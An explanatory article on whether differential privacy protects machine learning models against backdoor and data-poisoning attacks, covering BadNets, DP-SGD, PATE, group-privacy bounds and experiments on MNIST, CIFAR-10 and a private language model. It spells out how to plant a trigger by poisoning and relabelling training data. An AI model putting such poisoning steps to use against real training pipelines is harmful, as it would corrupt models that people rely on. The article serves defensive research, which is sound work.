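# Can differential privacy defend machine learning models against backdoor attacks?

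## Backdoors, differential privacy and the two ways of training privately

In a backdoor attack on a machine learning model, the attacker adds or alters some of the training examples so that the finished model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves on inputs that carry a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical property of a computation on data that limits how much any single record can change the result. Computer scientists developed it to protect the people whose records are in a dataset, but it might also defend against backdoor attacks, because if any one example barely affects training, a handful of bad examples should do little harm.

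Researchers have tested that idea since 2019, mostly on small image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed number of classes. They often use two datasets: MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes such as ships, cats and dogs. Both are very easy by 2026 standards, so the results are best read in the context of their time. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) is a recent attempt to use the idea to prove that models are robust.

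### How a patch backdoor works

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the form of attack that most of the later experiments copy. The attacker first picks a base class, such as the digit 7, whose images will receive the trigger, and a target class, such as the digit 1, to which the model should wrongly assign them.

1. Take some training images of sevens.
2. Add the trigger to each, for example by turning one pixel in the bottom right corner bright.
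3. Relabel these images as ones.
4. Put them in the training set and train the model in the usual way.
5. Once the model is in use, add the same bright pixel to any new seven. The model classifies it as a one.

Ordinary training on the altered data produces the backdoor. The training set now has plain sevens labeled 7 and sevens with a bright corner pixel labeled 1, and the network has to use that pixel as a feature to get a low error on both groups. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of their network that only detected the trigger. They had chosen the corner because it is always dark in clean MNIST images, so those images never activate the backdoor by accident.

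The attack almost always worked for all 90 ordered pairs of base and target digit that Gu and colleagues tried. Their clean network was 99.5% accurate, and the backdoored networks' error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher. Even in the worst case for the attacker, the network gave 99.91% of triggered images the label the attacker wanted. Backdoored images amounting to 10% of the training set were enough for the attack to work. A larger share made the backdoor more reliable but raised the error on clean images, so an attacker has a reason to keep the share small.

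In a second, more realistic case, they trained a detector of US traffic signs on images in which some stop signs had a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note and were labelled "speed limit". The model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a model without the backdoor. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

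In *BadNets*, a customer outsources training to the attacker. Differential privacy does not help that customer, who cannot make a hostile trainer add noise. It can help only when the defender controls the training and someone else controls part of the data. Du, Jia and Song (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*, give crowdsourcing as the natural example, since the trainer gathers data from people it has no reason to trust.

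In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) used this second setting for the broadest comparison of private training methods against backdoors in that period. They picked a base class and a target class at random, pasted a 4-by-4-pixel patch into the bottom right corner of half the base-class images, and relabelled those images as the target class. They left the other half unchanged so that the model would still learn what a normal base-class image looks like. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the attack on the full training set uses 2,500 poisoned examples. That is 50% of the base class or 5% of the whole training set, and papers report poisoning rates both ways.

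Unlike poisoning that simply makes a model worse, a backdoor doesn't show up in tests on held-out data, because that data contains no triggers. Gu and colleagues contrast their attack with earlier work on collaborative training, in which an attacker who poisoned 10% of the data could get a whole class misclassified 99% of the time. Anyone who tested that model on held-out data would notice the errors.

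Another kind of poisoning targets a single test input. Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, studied an attacker who replaces five training examples with five mislabeled copies of a chosen test input. This attacker must know the input in advance and gains nothing on any other. By contrast, an attacker with a backdoor can use it on every base-class input to which they can add the trigger, including inputs that did not exist when the model was trained.

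Another family of attacks does not interfere with training. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls them evasion attacks. The attacker alters an input at test time, often too slightly for a person to notice, and exploits weaknesses that a model has even when nobody has tampered with its training. A defence that limits the influence of training examples is not designed to stop these attacks.

### What differential privacy requires

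The definition concerns a training algorithm $M$ that makes random choices, so that two runs on the same data give different models. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example. The algorithm is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

The set $S$ can be the set of all finished models with any given property. For a backdoor, the relevant property is "classifies this triggered seven as a one". Let $D'$ be a clean dataset and let $D$ be the same dataset with one poisoned example added. Suppose that training on $D'$ produces a model with this property 1% of the time, by chance. Then training on $D$ produces such a model with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon} \times 1\% + \delta$.

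How much protection that gives depends on $\varepsilon$. The bound is about 1.1% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 2.7% at $\varepsilon = 1$. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 2,981 and the bound is far above 100%, so it rules out nothing, even for a single example. The second number, $\delta$, allows for a small probability that the pure form of the guarantee fails. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, recommend keeping $\delta$ below one divided by the number of training examples, and $10^{-5}$ is a common choice for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

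The pair $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ is called the privacy budget because every further use of the private data adds to the total. Changing or using the model after training does not add to this total, as long as the private data is not used again. The model's predictions therefore have the same guarantee as the model.

Comparisons between papers depend on how each defines neighbouring datasets. Abadi and colleagues count two datasets as neighbours if they are identical except that one has an extra example. Other papers count them as neighbours if one example has been replaced by another. An attacker who alters an existing image therefore takes one step under the second definition but two under the first, a removal and an addition.

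### Why it might stop a backdoor

Du and colleagues make the most direct case that differential privacy can defend against backdoors. A differentially private learner is stable, meaning that removing or replacing one training example hardly changes the model. Poisoned examples are outliers, training examples that do not fit the pattern of the rest. If there are only a few of them, a stable learner should produce a model close to the one it would have learned from the clean data alone, which would have no backdoor. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses a similar idea to prove that private learners resist poisoning in general when the attacker can change only a small number of examples, and that the protection shrinks as this number grows.

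The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the poisoned examples are few. Differential privacy limits the influence of any one example. For a group of examples it gives only a weaker guarantee, called group privacy, which deteriorates quickly as the group grows. A backdoor attacker uses many examples that all teach the model the same association. In the CIFAR-10 setting above there are 2,500 of them, about as many as the clean images left in the base class. It is not obvious that a learner should treat so many examples as outliers, since to the learner they look much like a small class with a very distinctive feature.

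In an experiment by Du and colleagues, ordinary outliers became harder to detect as they became more common in the training data. They mixed images of letters into a training set of digits, trained a network without differential privacy, and used the network's error on each image to pick out the letters. When 0.1% of the images were letters, the detection score was 99.92 out of 100. At 0.5% it fell to 92.12. They trained in batches of 200 images, so at 0.5% the average batch contained one letter, which they think is enough for the network to start learning letters. At 10% the score was 72.16, though they concede that a group this large may be part of what the model ought to learn.

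So the definition of differential privacy makes a backdoor less likely when the attack is very small. Evidence that differential privacy helps against larger attacks has to come from experiments with particular training methods. Two methods are the most common, though label-DP, a weaker variant that protects only the labels of the training examples, has its own.

### DP-SGD: clip each gradient, then add noise

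Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the program takes a batch of training examples and computes the gradient, a vector that gives, for each weight in the network, how fast the error would rise if that weight increased. It then moves all the weights a short distance in the opposite direction. DP-SGD, as Abadi and colleagues defined it, modifies the gradient before the weights move, using two extra settings. The clipping norm $C$ is the maximum length allowed for any one example's gradient, and the noise multiplier $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise added to the gradients, relative to $C$.

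1. Sample a batch by picking each of the $N$ training examples independently with probability $L/N$, so that a batch has $L$ examples on average.
2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of every example in the batch separately.
3. Clip: if $g_i$ is longer than $C$, scale it down to length $C$. Otherwise leave it alone.
4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate of the sum.
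6. Divide by $L$ and take a step of size $\eta$, the learning rate, in the opposite direction.

As one formula for the weights $\theta$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{L}\left(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i\rVert_2 / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

For example, suppose a model has two weights, the clipping threshold is $C = 1$, and a batch has four examples. Three are clean, each with the gradient $(0.3, -0.4)$. Its length is 0.5, so clipping leaves it unchanged. The fourth is poisoned and has the gradient $(3, 4)$, of length 5, which clipping scales down to $(0.6, 0.8)$. Without clipping, the four gradients add up to $(3.9, 2.8)$, and the poisoned example reverses the direction in which the second weight moves. With clipping, the sum is $(1.5, -0.4)$, and the second weight moves in the same direction as it would with only the clean examples.

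With $\sigma = 1$, the noise added next has a standard deviation of 1 on each coordinate, more than twice the size of that $-0.4$, so the model would learn very little from a batch of four. Real batches are larger. Abadi and colleagues used 600 examples for MNIST. In a larger batch, the gradients of many similar clean examples add up, while the noise stays the same size. The gradients of poisoned examples add up too. Because clipping limits each example's gradient but not the total from a group, thirty poisoned examples whose gradients all point the same way can push the model thirty times as hard as one.

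The privacy guarantee requires both clipping and noise. A raw gradient can be arbitrarily long, so without clipping, no fixed amount of noise could hide the presence of one example. After clipping, adding or removing an example changes the sum by at most $C$, and noise proportional to $C$ can mask a change of that size. Each example's gradient must be clipped before the gradients are summed. Non-private training often clips the average gradient of a batch to keep training stable, but a single large gradient can dominate that average. Clipping without noise limits each example's influence at every step but does not provide differential privacy.

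Each step uses some of the privacy budget, and training takes thousands of steps. Abadi and colleagues also introduced the moments accountant, a better way of adding up the privacy loss. For a run of 10,000 steps with 1% of the data in each batch, $\sigma = 4$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the best general formula of the time gave $\varepsilon \approx 9.34$, while the moments accountant gave 1.26. The smaller figure comes from a better proof about the same training run, with the same noise and presumably the same resistance to a backdoor. This matters when someone reports that a backdoor failed "at $\varepsilon = 1$", because $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on what one example can do, and several quite different runs can share it.

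Their non-private MNIST network was 98.3% accurate. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the private versions were 97% accurate at $\varepsilon = 8$, 95% at $\varepsilon = 2$ and 90% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

### PATE: let separate teachers vote

The other method adds its noise much later. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) called it Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. It trains many models on the private data, keeps them secret, and uses their votes to label public data to train a final model.

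1. Split the private training data into $n$ parts that do not overlap.
2. Train one model, a teacher, on each part. Any training method will do, and no noise is necessary at this stage.
3. Take an unlabelled public image $x$ and count the votes: $n_j(x)$ is the number of teachers that assign it to class $j$.
4. Add random noise to every count and label the image with the class that has the highest noisy count.
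5. Repeat for a fixed number of public images, then train a student model on them. Release only the student.

The privacy argument is easier to follow than the one for DP-SGD. Each private example is in exactly one part, so it can influence exactly one teacher. The most it can do is move that teacher's vote, which lowers one count by one and raises another by one. The noise only has to hide a difference of that size. In the original version it comes from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\gamma$, and each label then costs at most $\varepsilon = 2\gamma$. (A small $\gamma$ means more noise and more privacy. One sentence in the 2016 paper has this the wrong way round, but its theorem is clear.)

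For MNIST, Papernot and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.05$, which means noise on the scale of 20 votes and a privacy loss of 0.1 per label. A general formula gives a total of $\varepsilon \approx 5.80$ for 100 labels. They reduced this to 2.04 by taking the actual votes into account. When nearly all the teachers agree, changing one vote is very unlikely to change the outcome, so that label reveals very little. The student was 98.0% accurate.

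The student is needed because every answer from the noisy vote uses some of the privacy budget, so a public service that relied on the vote would eventually exhaust it. The teachers also had no privacy protection in training and may have memorised some of their data. The student sees only public images and a fixed number of noisy labels, so people can query it without limit. Unlike DP-SGD, this approach requires suitable public data.

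Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, improved the vote, and Razmi and colleagues tested this improved version, Confident-GNMax, against backdoors. It replaces the Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, which produces extreme values less often, and it refuses to label images on which the teachers disagree. It has a vote threshold $T$ and two separate noises:

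1. Take the highest vote count for the image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_1$, the selection noise.
2. If the result is below $T$, return no label. The student never trains on this image.
3. Otherwise add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_2$, the result noise, to the count of every class, and return the class with the highest noisy count.

The threshold is usually between 0.6 and 0.8 times the number of teachers. The selection noise is normally much larger than the result noise, because the first check adds to the privacy loss for every image, including those it rejects. The settings for MNIST were 250 teachers, $T = 200$, $\sigma_1 = 150$ and $\sigma_2 = 40$. The student received 286 labels with a total privacy loss of $\varepsilon = 1.97$ and reached 98.5% accuracy, compared with 99.2% without privacy.

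Those settings make the threshold check imprecise. An image on which 240 of the 250 teachers agree passes unless the selection noise is below $-40$, so with $\sigma_1 = 150$ it has a 61% chance of passing. An image on which the teachers split 130 to 120 needs noise above $+70$ and passes 32% of the time. If the first image passes, it almost certainly gets the majority label. If the second passes, the result noise makes the choice between the two classes nearly random. Images with strong agreement are still more likely to pass, and less selection noise would widen that difference but weaken the privacy guarantee.

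PATE obstructs backdoors in a rather different way from DP-SGD. An attacker whose poisoned examples end up in only a few parts of the training data wins only a few votes, whatever the noise. The split, the vote and the threshold are all in place before any randomness is added.

### How to tell whether a defence works

Experiments on backdoors measure attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy. ASR is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. In a BadNets-style attack, these inputs are test images of the base class with the patch added. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. Before any defence, the CIFAR-10 model of Razmi and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 91.24% and an ASR of 98.1%, and their MNIST model had a clean accuracy of 98.92% and an ASR of 100%. A good defence brings the ASR close to zero without reducing clean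 accuracy.

A defense has to be judged on both clean accuracy and ASR. The undefended models have excellent clean accuracy even though they are backdoored, because backdoors are designed not to affect clean inputs. A model that has learned nothing also has no backdoor. If it guesses at random among ten classes, its ASR is about 10%, down from 98.1%, but its clean accuracy is also about 10%. If it labels every picture a ship, its ASR is zero unless ship is the target class.

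This matters more for differential privacy than for most defences, because noise can produce that kind of model. In the letters-among-digits experiment of Du and colleagues, with 0.1% letters, moderate noise kept the detection score at or near 100. The score fell to 90.24 at $\sigma = 10$ and to 65.94 at $\sigma = 50$, where the network no longer trained properly. A low ASR from a network in that state would not be evidence of a defence.

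The ASR can also mislead because it counts only mistakes that land in the target class. If noisy training leads a model to classify a triggered dog as a frog when the attacker wanted a cat, the ASR falls even though the answer is still wrong. Even a clean model will classify some dogs as cats, so an ASR slightly above zero need not mean that a backdoor has survived. It helps to know the error rate on the base class, which an average over all classes can hide.

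Oprea and Jagielski make the general point in a stricter form. If a model gets an input wrong, they argue, it does not matter whether poisoning or privacy was the cause. They propose two measures for any defence against poisoning. The first, vulnerability, compares the defended model with an undefended one:

$$V = \frac{\text{attack on defended model} - \text{no attack, no defence}}{\text{attack on undefended model} - \text{no attack, no defence}},$$

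where each term is some measure of how far the attacker has got. They used the model's error on the attacked input, but the ASR would fit as well. With invented numbers, if the ASR is 1% on a clean model, 98% after an attack and 20% after the same attack on a defended model, then $V = 19/97$, or about 0.2. A value of 0 means that the defence has undone the attack, 1 means that it has made no difference, and anything above 1 means that it has made matters worse.

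They call the second measure friendly fire, which is the probability that the defence raises the error by more than some tolerance on inputs the attacker was not targeting. It can be computed for any subset of inputs, so it can reveal added errors on a rare kind of input that barely affect the overall accuracy. Oprea and Jagielski want it measured on clean training data as well as poisoned data, because a defender rarely knows whether an attack has taken place and the defence can raise the error either way.

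## What the definition of privacy guarantees against poisoned data

The definition of differential privacy covers a change to one training example, and a backdoor attacker changes more than one. The definition still limits the attacker, because a large change can be treated as a series of single changes, and the definition applies to each.

### From one poisoned example to k

Let $p_0$ be the chance that the trigger works after training on clean data, and $p_1$ the chance that it works after training on data with $k$ poisoned examples. Start from the clean dataset and put in the poisoned examples one at a time, which gives a chain of $k+1$ datasets. Nobody trains on the ones in the middle; they exist only for the proof. If $q_i$ is the chance that the trigger works after training on the dataset with $i$ poisoned examples, then the definition says that

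$$q_{i+1} \le e^{\varepsilon} q_i + \delta .$$

Two steps give $q_2 \le e^{2\varepsilon} q_0 + \delta(1 + e^{\varepsilon})$. Each further step multiplies everything so far by $e^{\varepsilon}$ and adds another $\delta$. After $k$ steps the $\delta$ terms form a geometric series, and the result is

$$p_1 \le e^{k\varepsilon}\, p_0 + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} .$$

This is the form of group privacy that Oprea and Jagielski use. It holds for any $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private training method and any trigger, including future ones.

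For example, suppose that a clean model falls for the trigger by chance 0.1% of the time, and that training has $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The middle column below shows the most that the formula allows. (The right-hand column needs an extra assumption, which comes next.)

| Poisoned examples | General bound on $p_1$ | Bound for Gaussian privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.24% |
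| 3 | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 15% | 4.0% |
| 6 | 41% | 6.9% |
| 7 | over 100% | 11% |
| 10 | over 100% | 34% |
| 20 | over 100% | 99% |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, five poisoned examples can raise the attacker's chances to about 15% at most. With seven, the bound is 110%, so it no longer limits the attacker. The bound depends mainly on the product of $\varepsilon$ and the number of poisoned examples, so reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 covers roughly ten times as many examples, and the bound stays below 100% for up to 68 of them. If the guarantee is for adding or removing one image, it covers only half as many examples when the attacker alters existing images.

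Razmi and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 used 2,500 poisoned images, so at $\varepsilon = 1$ the multiplier $e^{k\varepsilon}$ has more than a thousand digits. Keeping the multiplier down to 10 would require $\varepsilon$ below 0.001, and the accuracy of Abadi and colleagues' private MNIST networks had already dropped to 90% at the much larger $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Experiments with hundreds or thousands of poisoned examples therefore test protection that the definition does not guarantee.

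Some of the weakness comes from the arithmetic and not from the training. A pair $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ is one point on a curve, since the same training run satisfies the definition with a smaller $\varepsilon$ and a larger $\delta$, or the other way round. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, keep the whole curve. In the special case that gives their paper its name, a single number $\mu$ describes it: working out whether one record is in the dataset is at least as hard as telling a normal distribution with mean 0 from one with mean $\mu$, both with variance 1, after a single draw. For groups, the rule is very simple. In the notation used here, the version in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025), a paper on employment statistics, is

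$$\Phi^{-1}(p_1) \le \Phi^{-1}(p_0) + k\mu ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A method with $\mu \approx 0.27$ has $\varepsilon = 1$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$, and the right-hand column of the table uses that value. DP-SGD does not have exactly this shape, but Dong, Roth and Su prove that long sequences of private steps approach it under suitable scaling.

By this calculation, an attacker with seven poisoned examples can reach at most 11%, whereas the general formula gave no useful limit. With twenty examples, the limit rises to 99%. Dong, Roth and Su consider that a guarantee with $\mu$ of 6 or more provides almost no protection, and here $\mu$ reaches 6 for a group of 23 examples.

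*Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (Ganesh, 2024) computes DP-SGD's guarantee for a group directly, instead of converting it from the guarantee for one example. For a typical CIFAR-10 run of 2,000 steps with 1% of the data in each batch, the group's $\varepsilon$ at a fixed $\delta$ grew almost in proportion to the size of the group, whereas the standard conversion made it grow exponentially. With a noise multiplier of 1, a widely used software library that relied on the conversion returned an infinite $\varepsilon$ for groups of nine or more. *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (2024) reports a similar gain. For groups of 16, its exact analysis allowed over 1,000 steps of DP-SGD on a privacy budget that the general formula used up in fewer than 100.

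*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* uses the whole curve to get tighter guarantees for single predictions. This better accounting is useful, but it raises the limit in the example above only from six poisoned examples to perhaps fifteen, which is still far short of hundreds.

### A floor under the attacker's cost

Ma and colleagues proved a more general version, which covers any goal an attacker might have. They give every possible model a cost $C$, which is low when the model does what the attacker wants. Training is random, so the attacker tries to minimise the expected cost $J(D)$, the average of $C$ over the noise in training on dataset $D$. Their attacker is a strong one, who knows the whole training set, the learning method and the distribution of the noise, and lacks only the actual random draw. This attacker may alter,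 add or delete up to $k$ items, turning $D$ into $\tilde D$. If the cost is never negative and the learner has $\delta = 0$, then

$$J(\tilde D) \ge e^{-k\varepsilon} J(D) .$$

The proof turns the privacy definition's bound on probabilities into a bound on an average. The average of a non-negative quantity is the area under the curve that shows, for each threshold $a$, the probability that the quantity exceeds $a$. The definition applies to every set of models, including the set of models whose cost exceeds $a$, so changing one item can shrink the curve's height at every threshold by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The area therefore shrinks by at most the same factor. Repeating the argument for each of $k$ changed items gives the theorem.

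The theorem implies that an attacker must change at least $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\tau$ items to cut the expected cost by a factor of $\tau$. A tenfold cut requires changing at least 24 items at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and at least three at $\varepsilon = 1$. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the theorem does not rule out a tenfold cut from changing one item.

With $\delta$ above zero, the guarantee is weaker in two ways. First, the theorem now needs a ceiling $\bar C$ on the cost. The definition lets events of probability $\delta$ escape the $e^{\varepsilon}$ limit. If the cost had no ceiling, most of the average could come from such a rare event, and one changed item could wipe it out. Second, the floor can reach zero:

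$$J(\tilde D) \ge e^{-k\varepsilon}\left(J(D) + \frac{\bar C\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\right) - \frac{\bar C\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} .$$

When $\delta = 0$, no number of poisoned examples can reduce a positive expected cost to zero, but a finite number may be enough when $\delta > 0$. Suppose $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, as before, and the cost is the probability that the trigger fails, which is 99.9% after clean training. The lower bound on the cost is then zero with 13 or more poisoned examples, so the theorem no longer rules out a backdoor that always works. This $\delta > 0$ case is the one that normally applies to DP-SGD.

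Ma and colleagues then attacked private learners to see how close an actual attack could get to the floor. They used logistic regression and ridge regression, simple models with one weight per feature. They made the models private either by adding a random term to the function that training minimises or by training as usual and adding noise to the finished weights. The attack first picked the $k$ items to poison, either those with the largest gradients or those that changed most in a trial run where the attacker could alter every item. It then adjusted those items by gradient descent to lower the expected cost, keeping them within the normal range of the data.

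In one experiment with 317 artificial data points and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an attacker tried to push the model's weights toward chosen values by minimizing half the squared distance between them. Poisoning ten points reduced this quantity only to 3.43, while controlling all 317 reduced it to 1.20. The attacks improved steadily as the number of poisoned points rose from 20 to 100.

The attacks also worked on two real datasets. The first covered 310 orthopaedic patients, and the attacker tried to make a model with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ classify ten patients with abnormal spines as normal. This succeeded against both kinds of noise. The second covered 1,598 red wines, whose quality was predicted by a ridge regression with $\varepsilon = 1$. Poisoning 100 of the wines (6.3%) moved the model's score for a bad wine towards that of a good one. None of these attacks used a trigger, so they are evidence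 about poisoning in general rather than backdoors.

The best attacks stayed some way above the theorem's lower bound on the cost, though they came closer to it when Ma and colleagues weakened the privacy from $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to 0.5. They suggest two possible reasons for the gap. The theorem uses only the privacy guarantee and ignores how the learner works, so the true lower bound may be higher, or someone may find a better attack. The first reason probably explains much of the gap. With 100 poisoned points at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theorem allows the attacker to divide the cost by 22,000. But the learner adds noise whatever the data are, so even an attacker who controls every training point can't remove it, and that noise alone keeps the weights some distance from any target on average.

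### A bound computed for real models

For a backdoor, the natural cost is one minus the attack success rate (ASR). Vos, Vos and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning*, put this cost into the theorem for $\delta = 0$ and obtained

$$\text{expected ASR after poisoning} \le 1 - e^{-k\varepsilon}\,(1 - \text{expected ASR after clean training}) .$$

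This bound never reaches 100%, but it is better than the group privacy bound only when the attack is large. With five poisoned examples, $\varepsilon = 1$ and a clean rate of 0.1%, it allows an ASR of 99.3%, while group privacy allows 15%. Both bounds hold at once, so a defender can use whichever is lower.

A decision tree classifies an input by a series of simple tests, such as whether a certain pixel is bright. Vos and colleagues developed PrivaTree, a method for training such trees with $\delta = 0$, and attacked it by replicating the *BadNets* experiment. They used 11,200 MNIST training images to train the trees to distinguish the digits 0 and 1, and the attacker added copies of zeros that carried the trigger and the label 1.

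An ordinary tree had an attack success rate (ASR) of nearly 100% once the attacker had poisoned 0.01% of the training set, which is about one image. This can happen because a tree can use an entire split to separate one odd image from the rest. The private trees had an average ASR below 20% at both $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, with up to 1% of the training set, or 112 images, poisoned.

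The proof explains little of that result. With 112 poisoned images and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula allows an ASR of 99.999%. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the limit is meaningful, but it is still about 67% even if the clean rate is zero. The tree trained at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ was also only 77.7% accurate on clean images, compared with 95.1% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 99.6% for the ordinary tree. That is poor accuracy for a task as easy as telling a 0 from a 1, so part of that tree's ASR may be plain error.

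Vos and colleagues also computed how much overall accuracy the theorem guarantees after poisoning, this time on tables of ordinary data with two equally common classes. These are three of their results with PrivaTree:

| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | Clean accuracy | Guaranteed with 0.1% of the training set poisoned | Guaranteed with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagicTelescope (13,376 rows) | 0.01 | 58.5% | 52.9% | 20.1% |
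| MagicTelescope (13,376 rows) | 0.1 | 65.4% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| Covertype (566,602 rows) | 0.01 | 72.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Guessing gives 50%, so only the first of these guarantees is useful, and it applies to a model that is itself not much better than guessing. Covertype does worse because the theorem's guarantee depends on the number of poisoned rows rather than their share, and 0.1% of its roughly 450,000 training rows is 450 rows. At the same $\varepsilon$, it is therefore harder to guarantee protection against an attacker who can poison a fixed percentage of the data when the dataset is large. With more data, one can often train with a smaller $\varepsilon$, which partly offsets this.

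### What the bound compares and what it counts

Both $p_0$ and $p_1$ describe private training, so the inequality compares a private model trained on clean data with a private model trained on poisoned data. It doesn't compare either with a model trained without differential privacy. Oprea and Jagielski object that it therefore can't be used to decide whether to adopt differential privacy as a defence. They consider it more useful to someone who has to use differential privacy anyway, perhaps because of regulation, and wants to know how much robustness comes with it.

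In one of their examples, private training made matters worse. They trained logistic regression to tell threes from fives in MNIST, using the method that adds a random term to the training objective, and gave the attacker five mislabelled copies of a test image. On their vulnerability measure, where 1 means the defence made no difference, the median over the attacked images was 16.5 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 27.3 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Stronger privacy left the images worse off compared with ordinary training, even though it tightened the theorem's guarantee. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits only the damage the poison adds, because the noise had also done damage.

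The same problem affects $p_0$ in the worked example. Noise that makes a model less accurate can also make it more likely to put a triggered input in the target class by accident, and the bound multiplies that chance. If a very noisy model guesses at random among ten classes, $p_0$ is 10%, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ the bound passes 100% with the third poisoned example instead of the seventh.

The second limit concerns what counts as one change. So far the unit has been one training example, but whoever trains the model chooses it, and the bound depends on how many units an attacker changes. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model of one billion parameters that Google trained privately from the start. Its guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$, with $\delta$ near $10^{-10}$, applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training data could include the same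 document up to seven times, and a long document could fill several sequences. Repeated sequences count as separate units, so a single poisoned web page that entered the data seven times would be a group of at least seven. For a group of seven, the multiplier is $e^{7 \times 2}$, or about 1.2 million. The bound would then limit the attacker only if the clean model had less than a one in 1.2 million chance of responding to the trigger as the attacker intended.

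A larger unit can help the defender. In federated learning, many users train a shared model on their own devices and send in only their updates. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) applies the group privacy formula with the user as the unit, so $k$ is the number of malicious users. Each of them can then poison any number of their own examples without weakening the guarantee, but an attacker who registers fifty accounts adds fifty to $k$.

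If an attack with $k$ poisoned examples succeeds more often than the bound allows, the training was less private than its stated $\varepsilon$. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) uses poisoning to measure privacy in this way.

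## Experiments with DP-SGD: noise, clipping, optimizer and learning rate

The proofs give useful guarantees only against a handful of poisoned examples, or a few dozen when $\varepsilon$ is very small. DP-SGD might still stop larger attacks, because it clips every example's gradient and adds noise however many examples are poisoned. Researchers test this by planting a known backdoor, training with DP-SGD, and counting how often the trigger works.

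### A four-pixel trigger on MNIST

Du and colleagues got the most favourable results. As a trigger, they inverted four pixels in the bottom right corner of randomly chosen MNIST training images, and they raised each of these images' labels by one, with 9 becoming 0. They poisoned 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the whole training set and trained a small network with two convolutional layers. For the private runs they used batches of 200, a learning rate of 0.15 and 60 epochs (passes through the data). The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, both in percent, for runs with a clipping norm of 1.

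| Training | 300 poisoned (0.5%) | 600 poisoned (1%) | 3,000 poisoned (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.93 / 47.85 | 98.95 / 97.12 | 99.11 / 98.10 |
| Clipping, no noise | 97.66 / 0.23 | 97.84 / 0.35 | 97.46 / 0.30 |
| Noise multiplier 0.01 | 97.51 / 0.25 | 97.40 / 0.34 | 97.55 / 0.31 |
| Noise multiplier 0.1 | 97.55 / 0.25 | 97.70 / 0.28 | 97.34 / 0.39 |
| Noise multiplier 0.5 | 97.28 / 0.22 | 97.47 / 0.25 | 97.34 / 0.30 |

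The ASR was below 0.5% in every run with DP-SGD, including additional runs with clipping norms from 0.5 to 3. Ordinary mistakes would produce about the same ASR, so the backdoor seems to be completely gone. A model that is 97.5% accurate gets 2.5% of images wrong, and if it spreads those errors evenly over the nine wrong digits, each digit receives 0.28% of the images. Clean accuracy fell by one to two points in the runs above, and by 2.6 points in the worst of the additional runs.

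Du and colleagues also used the model's error to detect poisoned images, as they had done to detect letters among digits. With 5% of the images poisoned, detection scored 14.85 out of 100 after ordinary training and 95.33 after DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of 0.1. The model trained with DP-SGD fit the poisoned images poorly, as it would mistakes in the data, so its error on them was high enough to distinguish them.

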